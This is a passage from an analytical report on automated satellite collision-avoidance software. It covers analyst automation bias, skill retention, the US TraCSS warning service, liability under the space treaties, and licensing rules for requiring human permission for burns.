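Displays can also change decisions. In Westin's third experiment, nine trainee controllers used two versions of a conflict display. They understood the more informative version better, and with it they more often resolved conflicts by changing speed, alone or together with heading. A conjunction display that emphasized height difference might likewise lead analysts to choose different burns than one that emphasized Pc. Operators should test a new display on old cases before assuming that it only makes the same information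 clearer.

### When to require an independent judgment

To reduce automation bias, an operator can ask analysts to record their own decision before they see the software's. The Mars experiment gives only limited support for this practice. Every participant decided before seeing the recommendation, and many still changed a correct decision to a wrong one or did not correct a wrong one. No group saw the recommendation first, so the experiment cannot show whether the order helped.

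Recording the first decision also lets the operator see when the software changed someone's mind, which a record of final approvals would not show.

Requiring analysts to judge every case independently would also use up much of the time saved. In the earlier example of 200 three-hour studies a week, analysts would need 30 hours a week to work through a random 5 percent without seeing the software's answer. That could reveal a general pattern of errors, but each wrongly closed case would have only a 5 percent chance of being checked.

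A more efficient rule might require an independent judgment when Pc is diluted or changes sharply, when the other satellite can maneuver, or when the software's answer depends on one new message. In these cases analysts already disagree or the data are weakest. This choice of conditions is still conjecture, and the rule would miss any case where the software was wrong but the data looked ordinary.

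Operators could mix wrong recommendations with correct ones in training and check which ones trainees override. In the following invented example, ten of 100 recommendations are wrong.

| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations rejected | 25 | 25 |
| Wrong ones rejected | 9 | 2 |
| Correct ones rejected | 16 | 23 |
| Final decisions correct | 83 | 69 |

The table assumes that rejecting a recommendation means making the opposite go/no-go decision. Both analysts have the same override rate, but A catches nearly all the errors and B misses most of them. Both make fewer correct decisions than the 90 they would get by accepting every recommendation. Analyst A may still be the better safeguard if the nine errors A caught were missed collisions and the 16 unnecessary rejections used only a few grams of propellant. The operator has to count wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected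 recommendations separately and decide how much each matters.

### Keeping analysts able to take over

People who rarely do the work themselves may lose the skill to detect or correct a machine's errors. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on people working with AI, cites a warning that people may become less able to detect and respond to failures as autonomy increases. This warning is a reason for concern, but it doesn't measure skill loss, and no published data appear to show how quickly a conjunction analyst's skills fade.

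Automation could greatly reduce how much practice analysts get. Studying 200 conjunctions a week by hand would take about 15 full-time analysts, each handling about 13 cases a week. If software closed every case except the two that need a burn, and the operator kept four analysts to share the on-call duty, each analyst would see one case every two weeks.

Those cases would also give analysts only narrow practice, because they would see only conjunctions for which the software had proposed a maneuver. They could become good at checking burns but lose the ability to recognize dangers the software had missed, and new analysts might never acquire that ability.

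Analysts would preserve more of that ability by working some conjunctions by hand each week, especially if these included cases the software had closed. Operators could also repeat simulated exercises like the one in ESA's certification, with missing messages, faulty covariances and another satellite that changes course. Analysts would have to design a burn without the tool and have it ready before the last ground contact. Such practice is a reasonable precaution, but it is not known how often analysts would need it.

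## The US traffic coordination service and the authority to order a maneuver

Training and better displays can help an analyst judge a machine's advice, but the law determines whether the operator is free to reject it and who pays if the satellite then hits something. The US Department of Commerce is building a civilian warning service, the Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS). TraCSS tells operators about conjunctions, but neither it nor any international body orders them to maneuver.

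### What TraCSS sends

TraCSS began with Space Policy Directive-3. In this 2018 order, President Trump told the Department of Commerce to take over basic collision warnings from the military so that the military would have more time for national security. The first version started in September 2024 and covered about 1,000 objects. SatNews (2024) reported that test users received its messages through the military's website.

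The Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS User Handbook* (2026) describes a much larger service. TraCSS compares the whole catalog with itself twice a day and checks selected satellites against the catalog four more times. Operators therefore get new conjunction data messages (CDMs) about every four hours, compared with every eight from the military. TraCSS predicts orbits and finds close approaches with software from the military system, so matching warnings from the two services are not independent.

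An operator can also upload the path its satellite would follow after a possible burn. TraCSS usually screens the path within minutes, although a routine screening already in progress can delay this by up to 45 minutes. Other operators cannot see these trial paths, but the operator's final choice becomes public once it is uploaded.

The probability of collision (Pc) that TraCSS reports depends partly on assumed sizes. If an operator has not supplied its satellite's dimensions, TraCSS uses a radius of 5 meters, and it uses 1 meter for debris. The handbook warns that this can exaggerate the risk to small satellites, but it can also understate the risk to large ones. Pc grows roughly with the square of the combined radius, so for a possible collision between debris and a satellite with a true radius of 10 meters, the default would make Pc about 3.4 times too low.

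TraCSS does not design burns or make go/no-go recommendations. According to the handbook, an operator that receives a warning "may consider" a maneuver, plan it, screen it and upload the result. The service is purely advisory in the terms used for software authority, and it gives operators no instructions.

The duties in the TraCSS user agreement concern information. The Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS Data and Information Policy* (2025) requires users to answer data requests promptly, keep their entries current, make reasonable efforts to be accurate, and name a contact whom others can reach at any time. It encourages them to share ephemerides and maneuver plans regularly. The office can close an account without notice, but the agreement gives it no power over the satellite. The agreement defines an operator as an entity with "legal decision-making authority over the operation of a spacecraft."

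### A pilot service with an uncertain budget

TraCSS was still in its pilot phase in late August 2026 because of budget uncertainty, according to Jewett's *TraCSS Traffic Coordination System Remains in Pilot Mode Due to Budget 'Uncertainty'* (2026). She reported more than 70 satellite owners and operators. The Office of Space Commerce's *“Pilot User” Map* lists 52 pilot users and more than 11,125 satellites for June. Press reports give 11,345 satellites for August, which is plausible growth, but the office has not confirmed this.

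The satellite count overstates how widely operators use TraCSS, and the number of users is a better measure. SpaceX said in October 2026 that Starlink had more than 11,000 satellites, about two-thirds of all active spacecraft in low orbit. That leaves only about 5,500 others in low orbit, so TraCSS could not have reached its total without counting thousands of Starlink satellites.

The same press reports mention government programs from ten countries, but the official June count lists only two national government accounts, for the United Kingdom and Australia. The two figures may cover different categories, since a national account lets a government view the warnings for its country's satellites, while a government agency that flies satellites needs an operator account.

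The administration tried to cancel TraCSS in its 2026 budget proposal, but Congress restored at least part of the money. For 2027, the administration requested $11 million for the whole Office of Space Commerce, down from $52.5 million, according to FedScoop's *Space commerce official says TraCSS work continues despite budget uncertainty*. The office's director, Taylor Jordan, told a House subcommittee that work on TraCSS could continue under the request. He was considering having a contractor own the system, buying the data as a service, and charging user fees. ISS Tracker's *Office of Space Commerce weighing options for TraCSS user fees* reports that the first production version had been due in early 2026.

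Operators would still receive warnings if the pilot ended now. The Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS Frequently Asked Questions* says that the military service is running in parallel, although the military intends to stop routine warnings eventually. Funding will matter much more after that handover, because the user agreement makes service conditional on money from Congress.

### Who decides and who pays

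Under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, a state is responsible for the space activities of its private companies and must authorize and supervise them, which it does mainly through licenses. Within the terms of its license, the operator decides whether to move a satellite, as the Atlantic Council's *Space traffic management* (2022) notes.

No treaty gives one satellite a general right of way over another. Operators can agree privately on who moves, as SpaceX has done with several others, but many do not share their plans. At a congress in October 2026, SpaceX's Michael Nicolls said Starlink satellites had avoided about 650 active satellites of other operators over the previous few months. Only about half of those satellites belonged to operators that share ephemerides with SpaceX, according to UA.News' *SpaceX calls for data sharing after dangerous Starlink close approaches*.

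Under the 1972 Liability Convention, the launching state must pay for damage its space object causes on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, even if nobody was careless. If the object damages another country's satellite in orbit, the launching state pays only when the damage was due to its own fault or that of "persons for whom it is responsible." A launching state is one that launched the object, arranged the launch or provided the launch site, so one satellite can have several launching states.

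The convention does not define fault. Only states can bring claims under it, normally within a year of the damage. If they cannot settle, they can set up a claims commission, but its decision binds them only if they have agreed to be bound. A state can claim for damage to its companies, but the convention excludes damage that a launching state's space object causes to that state's nationals. So if two US companies' satellites collided, the companies would normally have to rely on US law and their contracts.

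No claims commission has ever ruled on fault in orbit, even after a working Iridium satellite and a dead Russian one collided in 2009, producing more than 2,000 pieces of debris. Defense Daily's *Issues Of Liability, Blame Unresolved After Satellites Collide* reported at the time that fault was undecided, and the collision led to no ruling that could guide later cases.

The Outer Space Treaty also requires states to consult before an activity that could harmfully interfere with others. Starlink's software makes about a thousand maneuvers a day, which is a reason to think that governments cannot consult about each one. Lack of time is a weaker reason, because the software usually acts hours before closest approach, long enough for a phone call. War on the Rocks' *Autonomy Has Outpaced International Space Law* (2025) overstates the problem when it argues that automated satellites decide in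 a split second and leave no time to consult. The article proposes instant consultation between the machines, which resembles what NASA and SpaceX tried with Starling.

### A collision after good advice, and after bad

Suppose a satellite operated from country A passes near one from country B. The software calculates a collision probability of 1 in 1,000 and recommends a burn. The analyst distrusts the covariance and overrides the recommendation, and the satellites collide. Now suppose instead that the software uses an outdated ephemeris for B's satellite and recommends an unnecessary burn. The analyst approves it, and the burn causes a collision.

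Country B would need to prove the following.

| | Analyst overrides good advice | Analyst follows bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | the recommended burn would have prevented the collision | the satellites would have missed without the burn |
| Fault | not moving was unreasonable, given the data at the time | relying on the advice was unreasonable, given the data at the time |
| A's likely defense | the data were too poor, and B could have moved | the tool was well tested, and B had not updated its ephemeris |

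Causation is easier to prove when operator A followed bad advice, because A's burn put its satellite in B's path. If A instead overrode advice to maneuver, neither satellite moved. Since neither had the right of way, B would have to explain why A had a duty to move and B did not. A license condition or a private agreement could create that duty, but without one the law is unsettled.

Fault is difficult to prove in both versions, because a bad outcome does not by itself show that the analyst was careless, and experts can disagree about the probability of a collision. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) describes an encounter in April 2021 between a dead weather satellite and a rocket body, for which the European Union's tracking service calculated a 1 in 5 chance of collision and others calculated 1 in 50. Neither object could maneuver, so the disagreement could not affect a decision to move one.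 If the estimates had been 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 30,000, the same tenfold gap would have put them on opposite sides of the usual threshold for maneuvering.

A tribunal would probably compare the analyst's conduct with accepted practice. It could look at NASA's threshold of 1 in 10,000, an industry guide such as Eutelsat's orbital safety white paper (2026), or a technical standard such as ISO's *Space systems — Identifying, evaluating and avoiding collisions between orbiting objects* (2026). Operators do not have to follow such guidance unless a license, law or contract requires it, but ignoring it could still be evidence of carelessness.

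The operator's own rules could also be used against it. An analyst who overrode a written threshold without recording a reason would be hard to defend. It is less clear whether a very cautious rule raises the legal standard. If a Starlink satellite failed to move at a Pc of 1 in a million, SpaceX would have broken its own rule but still met the threshold most operators use. Finding SpaceX at fault for that would punish operators for setting stricter thresholds.

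TraCSS could provide some of the evidence. Both operators receive the CDMs if they have registered, and a government with a national account can see those for its own satellites. Country B could therefore prove that A had a warning. But it would need A's internal records to learn why the analyst rejected the advice, or whether anyone had checked the ephemeris.

On a podcast from the satellite company Kratos, legal consultant Jesus Bernal argued that the chain of causation breaks down when private operators and automated systems all contribute to an accident. The convention avoids part of this problem, because B claims against a state and does not have to divide the blame between A's analyst and the company that wrote A's software. But B still has to show fault. If A bought a well-tested tool, trained its staff and followed its procedures, and the tool failed anyway, perhaps nobody was at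 fault, in which case B would bear its own loss. A court or commission might instead treat the software's error as the operator's fault, but none has ruled on the question.

If A pays B, A's national law determines whether A can recover the money from the operator. The operator might then have a contract claim against the software company. The operator could not expect compensation from the US government for a faulty TraCSS warning, because the Office of Space Commerce offers the service "as is" and says the government is immune from suits over the data. B could not use the convention to claim compensation for the warning either, because it makes states liable for their space objects, not for warnings they send to other operators.

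### What licenses require

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses satellites because it controls the radio frequencies they use. Under the rules it adopted in 2020, applicants had to certify that they would assess the risk after receiving a conjunction warning and reduce it "if necessary." Suggested steps included contacting the other operator and sharing ephemerides. The rules left the operator to judge whether a maneuver was necessary, so an operator that assessed a warning and decided against a burn could still comply.

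On July 22, 2026, the FCC replaced its satellite licensing rules, Part 25, with a new set, Part 100. The agency also asked for comments on further changes, according to DLA Piper's *FCC overhauls space and satellite licensing process* (2026). Before the vote, Wattles reported in *Collisions in space are a growing concern* (2026) that the rules would require operators to share real-time tracking data. SpaceQ (2026) confirms that the adopted rules require operators to share data, which also affects Canadian operators that want to serve the US market.

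Mandatory sharing of satellite paths would address a common cause of failed avoidance, since even good software may not prevent a collision with a satellite whose operator has not published its path. It would not settle which operator has to move, and in 2021 the FCC refused to place that duty on SpaceX alone.

The FCC's authority is in dispute. Brian Babin and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to the commission in February 2026 that Congress had never clearly empowered it to regulate space safety. Many lawmakers would prefer that the Department of Commerce do it. If a court agreed with Babin and Lofgren, operators could be freed from a duty to share data even though nobody had objected to that duty.

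Commerce has proposed a voluntary certificate for new kinds of missions, such as satellite servicing and orbital computing. Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Proposes ‘Space Commerce Certification’ Process* explains that the FCC could then waive its own debris rules and require the licensee to comply with the certificate. The office that runs TraCSS would then also set safety conditions for some of the operators it warns. Greenberg Traurig's *The GT Space Report* (2026) describes a Commerce pilot program for authorizing missions and says the program's value will depend on how the department carries it out.

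The European Commission proposed an EU Space Act in June 2025. The original draft would require satellite operators to subscribe to a collision avoidance service, and would apply from 2030 to both European companies and foreign companies serving the EU. The European Parliament and the member states can change the draft before it becomes law. Operators would find it harder to claim that they never received a warning under a compulsory subscription than under TraCSS, which they join by choice.

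### Separating the recommendation from the permission

In September 2026, an article in The Space Review proposed that automated systems keep a recommendation to maneuver separate from permission to carry it out. According to Mediasat's summary, the article objects to software that calculates Pc, compares it with a threshold and plans the burn, because an estimate of risk then becomes permission to change orbit. The right decision at a given Pc can also depend on the age of the data, the fuel left and whether the other object can move.

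The proposal has three layers: assessing the situation and its uncertainty, deciding with the consequences in mind, and holding the authority to act. An operator could approve small, reversible burns in advance, within set limits. Large orbit changes and burns near protected zones would need stricter conditions and coordination with others.

Mediasat credits the three layers to ESA, which may be a misreading. A Russian summary, *SpaceX за полгода выполнила 207 152 манёвра уклонения от столкновений Starlink* (2026), describes ESA's practice and then says that the layers are proposed "there," which could mean either by ESA or in the article. ESA may have contributed only the observation that a Pc above 1 in 10,000 puts several teams to work but does not automatically change the orbit.

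One objection to requiring permission is that it takes time. An earlier article in The Space Review makes this objection for military satellites, which might face a threat that arrives faster than people can respond. Ordinary conjunctions usually leave hours to respond, so a small operator has time for one more approval. For Starlink, the problem is the number of burns. The table assumes 1,140 avoidance maneuvers a day and one hour of study for each burn outside the preset limits. Its percentages are invented.

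| Burns outside the limits | Approvals a day | Eight-hour shifts a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 114 | 14 |
| 100% | 1,140 | 142 |

Preset limits therefore remove most of the objection if they cover nearly all burns. The satellite can make a burn within the limits without waiting for a person, because a person has already decided which burns to allow. If a tenth of the burns fell outside the limits, the operator would still need a large staff.

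Even a preapproved burn may have to wait, because someone must first screen the satellite's new path. If the satellite would otherwise have fired three hours before closest approach and a routine TraCSS run delays screening by 45 minutes, the same burn moves the satellite a quarter less by closest approach. Faster screening would recover that time, but removing the human approval would not.

"Reversible" also needs a careful definition. A satellite that speeds up by 1 centimeter per second falls about 1.3 kilometers behind its original schedule in 12 hours. An equal burn in the opposite direction stops the drift but doesn't close the gap. To catch up, the satellite has to brake by 2 centimeters per second, drift back for another 12 hours and then speed up by 1 centimeter per second. The full sequence takes a day, with three burns instead of one and four times the fuel. The fuel is still only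 about 9 grams for a 500-kilogram satellite, but other operators have to allow for a changed path throughout. A sensible limit would therefore cover how far the satellite may stray from its published path and for how long, as well as the size of each burn.

The proposal is more useful for preventing unnecessary burns than missed ones. In the hypothetical collision after an override, the analyst didn't need permission to reject the burn. To guard against that mistake, an operator would have to require a reason or a second opinion whenever someone rejected a burn above the threshold.

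The article also recommends that every alert include the age of the observations, the model, the covariance and the assumptions. CDMs already contain covariances. The assumptions matter too, because an analyst who does not know that TraCSS used a default radius of 5 meters cannot tell that Pc is too low for a larger satellite.

If a preapproved burn caused a collision, no analyst would have approved that particular burn, so a claimant would instead examine who set the limits, how they tested the software and whether they reviewed the limits after earlier failures. Those decisions are easier to document than an analyst's reasoning during a night shift. But one badly chosen limit could affect thousands of satellites at once, far more than a tired analyst's mistake, which usually affects a single conjunction.
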